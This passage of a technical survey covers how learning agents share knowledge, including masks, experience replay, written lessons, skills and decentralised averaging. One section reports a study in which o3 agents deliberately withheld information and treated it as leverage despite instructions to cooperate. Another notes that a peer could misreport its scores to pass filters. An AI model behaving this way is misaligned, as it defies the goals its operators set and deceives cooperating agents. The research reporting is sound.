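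Asking at fixed intervals is simple, but an agent may ask when it needs nothing, or struggle for a while before its next chance to ask. It could instead ask when it notices a gap in its own knowledge. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used random network distillation to detect such gaps. An agent trains one network to predict the output of a second, random network in the situations it meets. The predictions are worse in unfamiliar situations, so a large error suggests that the agent may need help. Any agent could start an exchange, and none had a fixed role as teacher or student. The method showed promise in a grid world, though Ilhan and colleagues say it needs more investigation.

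The idea of asking when unsure is much older. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) mentions a 1996 system by Clouse in which a learner asked its teacher for advice whenever its confidence was low, and a 2003 system by Nunes and Oliveira in which peers asked each other depending on self-confidence and trust. In Torrey and Taylor's own experiments, a trained agent watched a beginner play and chose when to tell it the right move, which it could do only a limited number of times.

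In the arcade game Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. They compared four ways of spending this budget:

- giving all the advice at the start
- saving it for important situations
- saving it for important situations in which the student had announced a wrong move
- the same, but with the teacher predicting the student's move instead of hearing it in advance

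The teacher estimated the total future reward after each possible move and measured importance as the highest estimate minus the lowest. If the available moves are worth 500, 480 and 20 points, the importance is 480. If they are worth 500, 490 and 480, it is only 20, and advice would make little difference.

The same 1,000 pieces of advice had quite different effects depending on when the teacher gave them. Correcting mistakes worked best overall. For one type of student, giving all the advice at the start was no better than giving none, while saving it for important situations or mistakes helped. Predicting mistakes also worked fairly well in Pac-Man, where the teacher guessed the student's moves correctly about 80% of the time in most pairings. It worked less well in a simpler driving task, where the teacher was right about half the time.

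These results probably make the selective methods look somewhat better than they are, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and reported the best. The method also assumes that the teacher has finished learning. In a group like MOSAIC's, every agent is still learning, so a teacher's estimates of what matters may be wrong.

Agents can also learn when to give advice. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) trained teachers to decide when to use a limited advice budget in Pac-Man. They also found that choosing a good teacher depends partly on how much its results vary relative to their average. By contrast, MOSAIC's score filter uses only the latest score, so an erratic peer that has just had a good run can pass it.

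An agent doesn't always need to ask for advice. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2020), students chose between exploring on their own, asking for advice and reusing advice they had already received. This beat methods in which students used each piece of advice only once. In an unpredictable environment, trying a suggested move once may not be enough to learn it.

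Nath and colleagues left learned timing out of MOSAIC. They note that it would make agents more autonomous, but that agents might also learn to take masks from others without contributing any.

### Where the filters can fail

MOSAIC's agents can exchange masks only because they all use the same underlying network. A mask would be meaningless in a network with different connections. Nath and colleagues suggest that LoRA modules, small sets of added weights that adapt a large language model to a task, could replace masks in larger systems. Those agents would still need a common base model, which limits who can join and perhaps what the group can eventually learn.

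The score filter compares raw rewards from different tasks. This works on the mazes, where the maximum reward for each task is 1. If the maximum were 10 in one environment and 1 in another, an agent scoring 0.9 out of 1 would request masks from a peer scoring 2 out of 10. Converting scores to a percentage of the maximum would help when the maximum is known. But even a fair score of how well a peer does its own task doesn't measure how much its mask would help with another agent's task.

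Both filters also depend on peers reporting honestly, since a peer could copy the embedding it received, claim a perfect score and pass.

The similarity cut-off of 0.5 is a further weakness. On the mazes, it falls between the average similarity for related tasks (0.85) and for unrelated ones (0.40), but nearly every peer could pass it in a setting where all the tasks look somewhat alike, and none might pass where they all look different.

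### Ranking instead of a fixed cut-off

A follow-up paper, *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, October 2026), replaces the cut-off with a ranking. It tested the ranking in a single agent that learns many tasks in turn and keeps a library of its old masks. The system, AMSC, uses nearly the same embeddings as MOSAIC but chooses among the agent's own past policies instead of its peers' current ones.

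AMSC first measures how many standard deviations each old task's similarity is above or below the library's average. A function called sparsemax then turns these values into weights that add up to 1, giving low-ranking tasks a weight of zero. If five old tasks have similarities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52, all five would pass MOSAIC's similarity filter, but AMSC gives the first two tasks weights of about 0.66 and 0.34 and ignores the rest.

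The new mask gets a share of 1/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of old masks chosen, and the old masks split the rest according to their weights. In this example the new mask gets 0.33 and the two old ones get about 0.44 and 0.23. AMSC also rescales the numbers behind each mask to the same overall size before adding them. Otherwise a mask with large numbers can dominate the sum regardless of its weight, a problem that MOSAIC's blending rule does not address.

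The table shows each method's average score over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | 28 mazes | 16 MiniGrid tasks | 10 robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMSC | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| MOSAIC, adapted to a single agent | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| All old masks, with learned weights | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| AMSC with randomly chosen masks | 0.35 | 0.36 | – |
| No reuse | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

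The comparison with randomly chosen masks is the most informative because it changes only which masks the agent uses, keeping their number and weights the same. Most of the gain comes from choosing the right masks. The method of making the embeddings seems to matter less, at least on the mazes, where six alternatives scored between 0.87 and 0.93, but on MiniGrid their scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.70.

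Nath and colleagues also tested whether similar tasks help each other. For each pair of tasks, they measured how much the older task's mask improved learning on the newer task, and compared this with the similarity of the tasks' embeddings. The correlation was 0.67 on the harder mazes and 0.48 on MiniGrid. On the mazes, AMSC regularly chose 81% of the helpful pairs and no harmful ones. On MiniGrid, it regularly chose only 19 of the 47 helpful pairs. Similarity is therefore useful for predicting what will transfer, but it misses many helpful pairs.

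On the robot-arm tasks, the adapted version of MOSAIC did worse than an agent that reused nothing. AMSC did slightly better than no reuse on average, but worse than a method that used every old mask and learned separate weights for each layer of the network. That method relied mostly on the new mask in the middle layers and almost entirely on old masks in part of the final layer. AMSC gives a mask the same weight in every layer, so it can't vary the mix between layers even when it has found the right masks.

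The two systems also differ in how often an agent should update its choice. On the mazes, AMSC scored 0.94 when it updated at every iteration and 0.83 when it updated every ten iterations, whereas frequent requests harmed MOSAIC. This is probably because AMSC calculates its weights from similarity and has nothing to relearn after an update, while MOSAIC discards the weights it has just trained.

AMSC's advantages may not carry over to a group. An agent searching its own library finds only masks from completed training, and there is no reason to doubt their scores. Removing MOSAIC's score filter made almost no difference in this setting, which fits the earlier finding that the filter matters mainly while peers are still learning. A group version of AMSC would probably need to restore the filter.

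Ranking also means that AMSC reuses the least dissimilar mask even when nothing in the library is relevant, whereas a MOSAIC agent can end up requesting nothing. Nath and colleagues leave open how an agent should recognise that it would do better without help.

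## Choosing what to send, and in what form

An agent can pass on what it has learned by sending a mask, the data it trained on, a recording of its attempts, its whole network, a written lesson or a working program. The choice affects how much work the sender does beforehand, how much it transmits, what the message reveals and which peers can use it.

### What each form costs and reveals

| Form | Work before sending | Size | What it gives away | Who can use it |
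|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data, such as labelled images | Choosing examples | Large | The data themselves | Any learner that takes the same kind of input |
| Recorded experience | Choosing which attempts or steps to send | Medium to large | Where the agent was and what it did | Agents with the same observations and actions, or any model that can read it if it is text |
| All of a model's weights | Training | Large, but the same however much data went in | Everything the model can do | Agents with the same network |
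| A mask, or an adapter (a small set of added weights) | Training | Small | One skill | Agents with the same underlying network |
| A written lesson | Reviewing experience and summing it up | Very small | Whatever the author wrote down | Any agent that understands the language |
| An executable skill | Writing code and running it successfully | Very small | The method | Agents with the same programming interface |

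A network with one million 32-bit weights takes up 4 MB. A mask needs only one bit per weight, so it takes up 125 kB, or 1/32 as much. An uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up about 3 kB, so the mask is as large as about 41 such images and the full network as large as about 1,300. A statement in OpenKAGE's shared store can have at most 400 characters, or about 1 kB.

The mask is this small only if the receiver needs only the switches. To blend masks by MOSAIC's rule, the receiver needs the number behind each switch, and a million of those at 32 bits each take up 4 MB again.

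Soltoggio and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the more an agent computes before sending, the less it has to transmit. Compact forms also require the agents to have more in common. Any agent can train on a set of images, but agents can exchange masks only if they use the same neural network, and written lessons only if they use the same language. Another advantage of data is that a well-chosen sample can include a task's rare exceptions.

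The size of a message is only a rough guide to how private it is. Sending data exposes whatever the data contain, and model-generated data can also pass on traits of the model that a reader wouldn't notice. Weights and masks don't contain the training examples, but someone might still be able to recover information about those examples. The privacy of written lessons depends on what their author includes. OpenKAGE's agents are told to leave dates and coordinates out of their lessons, but nothing checks that they do.

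*Distributed Continual Learning* (Le, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared three of these forms. Its agents each learned a series of image-classification tasks and shared training examples, whole networks or modules. A module is a small, self-contained piece of network that an agent can combine with others, so two agents can exchange modules even if the rest of their networks differ. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of agents with modular networks at the end of training.

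| What the agents shared | CIFAR-100 (photographs) | Mixed tasks | KMNIST (Japanese characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0 | 88.6 | 80.6 |
| Training examples | 71.9 | 89.0 | 82.6 |
| Whole networks (best of four methods) | 71.8 | 88.5 | 80.5 |
| Modules | 76.8 | 89.7 | 81.8 |
| All three | 77.1 | 90.3 | 82.9 |

Modules were clearly the best single form on CIFAR-100, the hardest dataset. On the easier datasets the differences were small, and examples sometimes beat modules. Sharing whole networks made almost no difference on the mixed tasks, where the agents had drifted into three groups with different kinds of images. Averaging the weights of agents that do different things probably blurs what each has learned.

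Modules also improved accuracy the most for each number transmitted, about 12 times as much as examples and about 46 times as much as whole networks. But only part of the modular agents' advantage comes from sharing. On CIFAR-100, agents that shared nothing scored 63.1% with ordinary networks and 70.0% with modular ones. Sharing modules then added about as much again.

### Broadcasting or waiting for a request

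Broadcasting means sending knowledge to all peers without waiting for a request. Every peer then gets it as soon as it exists, including peers that need it but wouldn't have requested it. But many peers will receive knowledge they already have or can't use. If 100 agents each broadcast one 125 kB mask, the network carries 100 × 99 = 9,900 copies, or about 1.2 GB. If each agent instead requests masks from three peers, it carries 300 copies, or 37.5 MB, plus the queries.

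On-demand sending avoids all that traffic, but an agent has to identify what it lacks and describe it. In Le and colleagues' experiments, an agent requesting examples picked out those it got most wrong and asked its neighbours for similar ones. If the traffic limit allows 100 examples, the agent has to choose between, for instance, the 5 nearest matches to each of 20 hard cases and the 20 nearest matches to each of 5.

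For modules, the sender chose what to send by estimating how useful each of its modules would be to a particular peer. One simple estimate is the number of categories that two tasks share, divided by the number of distinct categories across both. If one agent has learned to tell cats, dogs and horses apart and the other needs cats, dogs and cows, the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The receiver could trust these scores, or try each module briefly and keep the one that worked best.

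Many systems combine the two approaches. L2D2-C and MOSAIC agents broadcast their queries but send masks only on request. A shared store removes duplicate copies, but agents must still decide what is worth storing.

### Sending the most surprising experiences

An agent that broadcasts needs a rule for what to send. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2024) bases this rule on surprise. Its agents are small game-playing networks that learn to estimate Q, the total future reward to expect from an action in a given situation. Each agent stores its experience as transitions and trains on samples of them. A transition is a single step, made up of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed.

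The surprise of a transition is the gap between the agent's estimate before the step and a better-informed estimate after it:

surprise = |R + γ max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A)|

S is the situation, A is the action, R is the reward and S′ is the next situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in S′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent expected a total of 2 from a move. The move brings a reward of 1 and leads to a situation where the best action looks worth 5. The surprise is |1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2| = 3.5. If the agent had expected 5.4, the surprise would be only 0.1, and the agent would have little to learn from the move.

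Each agent compares the surprise of a new transition with that of its last 1,500. To share about 10% of its experience, it sends the transition if its surprise is at least as large as the 150th largest. All its peers then add the transition to their own stores. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried sending transitions at random with a probability proportional to surprise, which worked about as well or somewhat worse. They suspect that random selection sometimes leaves out a valuable transition, which has only one chance to be sent.

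They tested the method on several games, including three in which groups of agents chase, fight or flee. The table shows total reward. In the last column, agents shared roughly their most surprising 10%.

| Game | Training steps | No sharing | Selective sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit (agents surround moving targets) | 800,000 | 181.4 | 454.5 |
| Battle (two teams fight) | 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 |
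| Adversarial Pursuit (prey avoid predators) | 300,000 | −719.8 | −506.3 |

In Pursuit, agents that sent all their transitions finished slightly below agents that sent none, and agents that sent between 1% and 10% did best. Sending a small random sample brought no significant improvement in Pursuit or Battle, so the agents had to send few transitions and choose them well. In Adversarial Pursuit, the pattern was less clear and depended on how long the agents had trained.

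Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't establish why sharing everything failed. One possible reason is that an agent whose store is mostly other agents' routine steps gets too little practice with the situations its own behaviour leads to. In a group of eight that shares everything, seven eighths of each agent's store comes from others. If each agent sends only 10% of its steps, that share falls to about 41% (0.7 ÷ 1.7), and at 1% it is under 7%.

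The rule uses the sender's surprise as a stand-in for how much the receiver would learn. The two roughly match when all the agents observe, act and affect the world in the same way, as they did in these games. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't expect the rule to work where agents differ greatly. Using each receiver's surprise would be more accurate, but the sender would need access to every receiver's estimates, which would effectively centralise the training.

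### Sharing attempts as text

Language models can share experience more widely, because models with quite different networks can use the same rollout if it is written as plain text. *Sharing is Caring*, by Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), describes SAPO, a method that uses such sharing to train many models at once. The team has a stake in the result because it works at Gensyn, a company that runs a decentralised training network.

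Each node, a computer that trains its own model, repeats four steps:

1. It takes several questions with checkable answers and has its model write eight attempts at each.
2. It broadcasts some or all of the questions, with the correct answers, the attempts and a description of how to check them.
3. It builds a training set from a chosen number of its own questions and a chosen number from other nodes.
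4. It scores all the attempts itself and trains its model on them as if the model had written every one.

Nodes can select from the common pool however they like. In the main experiment, they discarded all questions where they could learn nothing from comparing the attempts, then chose at random from the rest. The training method rewards an attempt for scoring above its group's average. If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them.

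Amico and colleagues trained eight copies of a small model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for 2,000 rounds on tasks that included arithmetic, logic and calendar puzzles. Each copy trained on eight questions per round, and only the mix of those questions changed.

| Own questions | Other nodes' questions | Total reward | Gain over no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 854 | 52% |
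| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | 94% |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | 68% |

An even mix worked best. The answer format that the checking program expected spread almost at once. Amico and colleagues had originally rewarded correct formatting separately, but they dropped that reward because the nodes picked up the format from each other.

Nodes that took six of their eight questions from others still beat isolated nodes, but their performance swung sharply as they repeatedly learned and forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest this happens because good models slip back when they train on the attempts of worse ones, and because the pool deteriorates when everyone draws on it heavily and contributes little. With the even mix, each node takes four questions from the pool each round, and the eight nodes together add 32. When each node takes six, they add only 16.

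Part of the gain may come from filtering rather than sharing. Nodes that shared could throw out uninformative questions and replace them from the pool, while isolated nodes had to train on everything they produced. A fairer baseline would let isolated nodes generate extra questions and discard the uninformative ones too. However, the nodes with an even mix earned a higher reward than the isolated nodes while writing only half as many attempts.

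The results were also weaker outside the laboratory. In an open trial, thousands of volunteers ran the method on their own computers with various models. After about 175 rounds, the same small Qwen2.5 model did significantly better in the group than alone. A somewhat stronger model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well alone as in the group. Nodes in this trial chose from the pool at random without filtering, and Amico and colleagues think better selection might have helped the stronger model. That would fit Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that a random sample of experience is of little use, but nobody has yet tested better selection in this setting.

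### Merging lessons and leaving skills alone

OpenKAGE, the Minecraft system of November 2026, rewrites shared lessons but leaves shared skills unchanged. Yuan and colleagues reason that agents read lessons as advice, so clearer wording can only help, but run skills as code, which rewriting can break.

The aggregator, a language model, merges the lessons. It combines different wordings of the same insight and notes when several agents have reached it independently. If two lessons conflict, it first checks whether they hold under different conditions, such as by day and by night, and corrects one if it is wrong. It also adds new details to existing entries where it can. Agents later retrieve lessons relevant to their current goal.

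A skill reaches the other agents the morning after its author writes it. Every agent's program can then run the code of every skill, so writing a skill in effect broadcasts it. To save space, each agent sees only one-line descriptions of the 20 skills with the best records and of any others that match its goal. The system counts how often each skill runs without an error, whichever agent runs it. Only the author can revise or withdraw a skill.

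For example, an agent named Carol wrote a skill called `staircaseClimbToSurface` on day 2 of one run. All three agents used it from day 3 onwards. By day 30 it had run successfully 114 times, and 81 calls had come from agents other than Carol.

This kind of reuse was common. By day 30, an agent using the default language model had about 132 skills available and had written only about 44 of them. Whichever language model the group used, between 62% and 65% of all skill calls were to a skill that another agent had written. With the default model, 5.6% of calls to borrowed skills produced an error, compared with 6.9% of calls to an agent's own skills. These error rates show that the code was portable, but they don't measure how useful it was, because a call without an error may still have failed to do what the agent wanted.

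Yuan and colleagues also tested what merging adds by running a version of the system without the aggregator. Lessons went into the shared store word for word, while skills circulated as usual.

| Version | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian | Deaths per agent | Repeated deaths per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lessons | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 16.2 | 7.4 |
| Unmerged lessons | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 17.6 | 10.8 |
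| No sharing | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 17.4 | 8.1 |

A death counts as repeated if the same agent has already died nearby from the same cause. Sharing unmerged lessons seems to have been no better than sharing nothing, and possibly worse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the unmerged store filled up with separate accounts of the same failure, so agents read about what had happened instead of what to do. The evidence is thin because each version had only ten groups, and the six agents that found obsidian came from only four groups.

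New groups can also reuse lessons and skills from an earlier group. Yuan and colleagues gave one group's store to new groups that ran on a different, weaker language model. The new agents died an average of 19.7 times each, compared with 25.7 for agents that started with nothing, and seven of nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine. A mask could not have been transferred this way, because the two models have different networks. However, the comparison included only three groups of each kind, and all the inherited knowledge came from one store.

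With the default model, OpenKAGE processed about 4.2 times as much text per game day as agents without memory, and a full run took about 1.6 times as long. Reviewing the day and merging lessons accounted for 62% of that text.

The aggregator also centralises the system, because it alone decides how the group's common lessons are worded. If it drops a condition or settles a conflict wrongly, all three agents may act on the mistake. The group also has to wait while the aggregator works. A group without an aggregator would need another way to merge lessons. Each agent could perhaps merge the ones it receives, but that would multiply the work, and the agents' records might gradually diverge.

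### Taking without giving

In most of these systems, agents share because their designers programmed them to. An agent that could choose might take what others send and contribute nothing, because preparing and sending knowledge uses its time and bandwidth while the benefit goes to other agents.

Suppose ten agents share records, and contributing a record costs an agent 1 point but gives each of the other nine 0.5 points. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 9 × 0.5 − 1 = 3.5 points. But an agent that stops contributing while the others continue gains 4.5, and each agent does better by withholding whatever the others do. If they all withhold, they all get nothing. SAPO's unstable mix had a similar effect on the pool without any selfish intent, because every node drew heavily on attempts that few were producing.

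Language-model agents sometimes withhold knowledge even when they lose nothing by sending it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten agents hold different pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public list shows who holds what. An agent can send a copy of any piece it holds for free and keep its own, but only the agent that completes a task earns the $10,000 for it. All the agents are told to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

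The best strategy is to ask for everything you need, send everything others ask for and submit finished tasks immediately. A simple program that does this completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues compared groups of ten identical language models with this program. To separate unwillingness from inability, they also ran versions in which the software made all the requests, or sent all the replies, for the agents. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total.

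| Model | Agents do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Bonus for sending | Explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 | 77 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 10 |

OpenAI's o3 did very badly until the software sent its replies for it, so it evidently knew how to request information and complete tasks. Its recorded reasoning also suggests that it withheld information deliberately. About 39% of its private notes mentioned holding information back or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. It treated information as something to trade, although the game had no market. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly even with automatic replies, so it mainly lacked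 the ability to request information and complete tasks.

The results for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues count both as unwilling to cooperate, but withholding alone would not explain why their output fell by more than half when requests were automatic instead of made by the agents themselves. Perhaps the number of automatic requests overwhelmed them. When o3-mini's agents made their own requests, they answered about 95% of them truthfully.

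Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first paid agents a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece they truthfully sent. This nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half that of the simple program. The second explained the best strategy in the instructions, which helped GPT-5-mini more than the bonus did but helped o3 less. The third hid other agents' earnings and other public information, along with the agent's own earlier notes. This more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's small output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%, perhaps because Claude had been using that information to coordinate.

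All eight models in the experiment date from 2025, and current models may behave differently. Sending was also free, so the experiment doesn't show whether such small bonuses would be enough when sharing has a cost. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models were more likely than other models to take without contributing in games where contributions had a cost.

One remedy that needs no authority is for agents to send only to peers that send something back. o3 tried a version of this by waiting for replies before it would share, but if every agent waits for another to go first, none of them shares anything. A bonus for sending avoids this problem, but someone has to award it, check that what an agent sends is true, and avoid rewarding the same piece twice. In Yadav and colleagues' game, the software did all of this. Amico and colleagues leave the design of incentives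 for open networks like theirs to future work.

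## Combining what peers have learned without losing variety

An agent that receives knowledge from its peers must combine it with its own. In MOSAIC, each agent blends the masks it receives into a policy for its own task, so the agents stay different. A common model may be more useful when all the agents are learning the same task. Agents can reach one without a server by repeatedly averaging their models with those of their neighbours. But averaging removes the differences between agents, and on hard problems a group may need those differences to find a good solution.

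### Averaging with neighbours

In the simplest case, each agent holds a single number. In every round, it replaces that number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. For the whole group, the rule is

x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of the agents' numbers after *t* rounds, and W is a table of weights. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*'s number, so each agent needs to know only its own row. The group settles on the exact average of the starting numbers if W meets these conditions:

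- Agents give weight only to themselves and their neighbours, and no weight is negative.
- Each row adds up to 1, so agents that already agree stay in agreement.
- Each column adds up to 1, so every agent has the same total influence and the group's average never changes.
- A chain of neighbours links every agent to every other.
- Each agent keeps some weight on its own number. (Two agents that simply adopted each other's number would swap 12 and 0 for ever.)

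Suppose four agents form a ring, and each gives a weight of one third to its own value and to each of its two neighbours' values. Agent 1 starts with 12 and the others with 0, so the average is 3.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 2.67 | 3.11 | 0.33 |

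The largest error falls to a third of its size each round. A simpler example shows why. If agent 1 is 3 above the average, agent 3 (opposite it) is 3 below, and the other two are exactly on it, then one round leaves agent 1 at 1 above and agent 3 at 1 below. The pattern of differences keeps its shape but shrinks to a third of its size. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of W, and the factor by which it shrinks, here 1/3, is its eigenvalue.

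When W is symmetric, as it is here, any set of starting numbers is a sum of such patterns. The pattern in which all the agents agree has an eigenvalue of 1 and never shrinks. The speed of convergence therefore depends on the slowest-shrinking of the other patterns, whose eigenvalue has the second-largest absolute value, λ. After *t* rounds, the overall disagreement is at most λᵗ times its starting value. In the ring of four, the other eigenvalues are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3, so λ is 1/3.

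Large rings are much slower, because a number travels only one step per round. With *n* agents, λ is (1 + 2 cos(2π/*n*)) ÷ 3, which is 0.9987 for 100 agents. The table compares this ring with two alternatives for the same 100 agents. The ring's figures are a worst case, and those for random pairs are based on the expected error.

| Who averages with whom | Messages per round | Rounds to cut disagreement 100-fold | Total messages |
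|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed neighbours in a ring | 200 | about 3,500 | about 700,000 |
| Everyone with everyone | 9,900 | 1 | 9,900 |
| Random pairs, redrawn each round | 100 | about 14 | about 1,400 |

Pairing agents at random works well because each agent's number soon mixes with numbers from across the group. The squared error roughly halves each round, however many agents there are.

All of this assumes that every agent follows the rule. Suppose agent 1 in the ring of four ignores its neighbours and always reports 12. The agents' values are 12, 4, 0, 4 after one round and about 12, 8.5, 7.1, 8.5 after five. After twenty rounds every agent is above 11.8, and the group converges to 12. Agent 1's row in W is now 1, 0, 0, 0, so the rows still add up to 1 but the columns don't, and agent 1 alone determines the final value.

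A broken sensor in agent 1, or a program that had stopped updating, would have the same effect as deliberate hostility. Adding honest agents would slow the drift but not change where it ends, unless the agents use robust averaging, which discards or limits extreme reports.

### Learning and averaging at the same time

Agents can average the weights of a neural network in the same way, one by one. In decentralised gradient descent, each agent also takes a learning step on its own data in every round:

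xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − η ∇fᵢ(xᵢ(t))

The sum averages agent *i*'s model with its neighbours' models. The function fᵢ measures the model's error on agent *i*'s data, and its gradient ∇fᵢ is the direction in which that error rises fastest. The agent takes a step of size η in the opposite direction. *SPICE* (2026) traces this combination of averaging and gradient steps to D-PSGD, which Lian and colleagues published in 2017. Later work extended the method to networks that change over time and to several learning steps between exchanges.

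If all the agents have similar data, their learning steps point roughly the same way and averaging mostly cancels out noise. If their data differ, each agent's own data keep pulling it away from the others. Suppose the four agents in the ring are each learning one number, and their data favour 12, 0, 0 and 0. Each agent's error is half the squared distance from its favoured number, so the best common answer is 3. With η = 0.1, the agents settle at 3.99, 2.79, 2.43 and 2.79. With η = 0.01, they settle closer together, at 3.11, 2.98, 2.93 and 2.98, but learning takes about ten times as long.

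The gap is far larger in a network that mixes slowly. In a ring of 100 agents whose data vary gradually from one side to the other, a step size of 0.1 would preserve nearly 99% of the differences.

This method could ease a bottleneck in training large language models. The machines that train a model in a data centre usually average with all the others in step, through an operation called All-Reduce. This can saturate the connections between them, and the slowest machine holds up the rest. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) argues that averaging with only one or two neighbours at a time makes both communication and learning more efficient. *SPICE* reduces the traffic further by sending only some of a model's weights in each exchange and using a memory to correct for those left out.

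*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public decentralised training run in 2025 that split a 7.5-billion-parameter model into stages and gave them to different machines. The run is good evidence that large models can train outside a single data centre, but it provides little evidence about averaging between neighbours.

### Agreeing on only part of a model

A common model may also suit none of the agents. In the example above, three agents need 0 and one needs 12, so the average, 3, is wrong for all of them. The same problem probably explains why sharing whole networks hardly helped Le and colleagues' agents on mixed tasks.

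*Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition* (Rostami, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes CoLLA, a system in which agents agree on general knowledge while keeping what is specific to each task. Each agent has a knowledge base L, a table whose columns are reusable building blocks. For each task, the agent learns a short list of weights *s*, most of them zero, and the model for that task is the product L*s*. Neighbours exchange their knowledge bases but not their data or task weights.

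For each pair of linked agents, CoLLA keeps a running total of how far their knowledge bases have differed, rather than simply averaging them. The longer a difference lasts, the more strongly this total pushes the two knowledge bases together. After enough exchanges, the agents agree on a single knowledge base, L, that takes account of every task the group has seen.

Rostami and colleagues tested this on the same groups of 2 to 19 agents with and without communication. The table shows how much prior learning improved an agent's first attempt at a new task, compared with learning that task from scratch.

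| Prediction task | Agents | Sharing | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mines in radar images | 2 | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Facial expressions | 3 | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| London students' exam scores | 6 | 29.6% | 29.3% |
| Customers' ratings of computers | 19 | 51.4% | 38.0% |

Only the last gain is large, perhaps because each of the 19 agents had just ten small tasks and so learned little alone. It is unclear whether sharing also improved the final results, since Rostami and colleagues say in one place that it did and in another that both versions end up at the same level. Networks with more links generally learned faster. The agents had to work synchronously, in a fixed order and over fixed links, and they used simple linear models.

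CoLLA's designers chose the links, and every agent had to agree with its neighbours, even when their tasks were unrelated. *Decentralized and Lifelong-Adaptive Multi-Agent Collaborative Learning* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents DeLAMA, a system in which the agents work out whom to collaborate with. DeLAMA alternates between two steps. The agents first compare their models and set the strength of the link between each pair, favouring links between similar models and keeping the number of links small. Each agent then updates its model using those of its collaborators. The links change as the tasks change. Each agent also keeps a compact mathematical summary of its past errors, so it doesn't need to store old data.

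DeLAMA inferred these relationships better than other methods, including several with a central server. Tang and colleagues also report a 189% improvement in classification accuracy. That is nearly a threefold increase, so the baseline must have been right less than 35% of the time. The designers had first trained the procedure for choosing collaborators on example tasks, so the agents weren't entirely self-taught.

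### Why well-connected groups settle early

A group that reaches agreement faster also loses variety faster. In the ring of four, two thirds of every difference between the agents disappears in each round. This helps if the differences are errors, but they may also be different ideas about how to solve a problem. Averaging can even spoil two good solutions. If one agent has learned to steer left around a tree and another to steer right, averaging what they learned produces an agent that drives straight into the tree.

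Agents that copy whole solutions avoid such useless compromises, but they can still lose variety. *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, by Lazer and Friedman, describes a simulation in which less successful agents copied more successful ones. On a complex problem, networks that spread information quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run. In their 2007 article on the same question, a network in which agents had only nearby neighbours eventually did better than a fully connected one.

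Hard problems have many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere. In a fully connected group, everyone soon copies the best early solution and continues searching from the same place. That solution takes many rounds to spread through a sparse network, so a distant agent may find something better in the meantime.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) showed in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* that this result depends on how the agents copy. They simulated 100 agents searching for the best string of 15 binary digits. In the hard version, each digit's contribution to the score depended on seven others, so changing one digit could reduce the contributions of others. In each step, an agent looked at the solutions of a few contacts and adopted one if it was better than its own. Otherwise,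 it tried changing one of its own digits.

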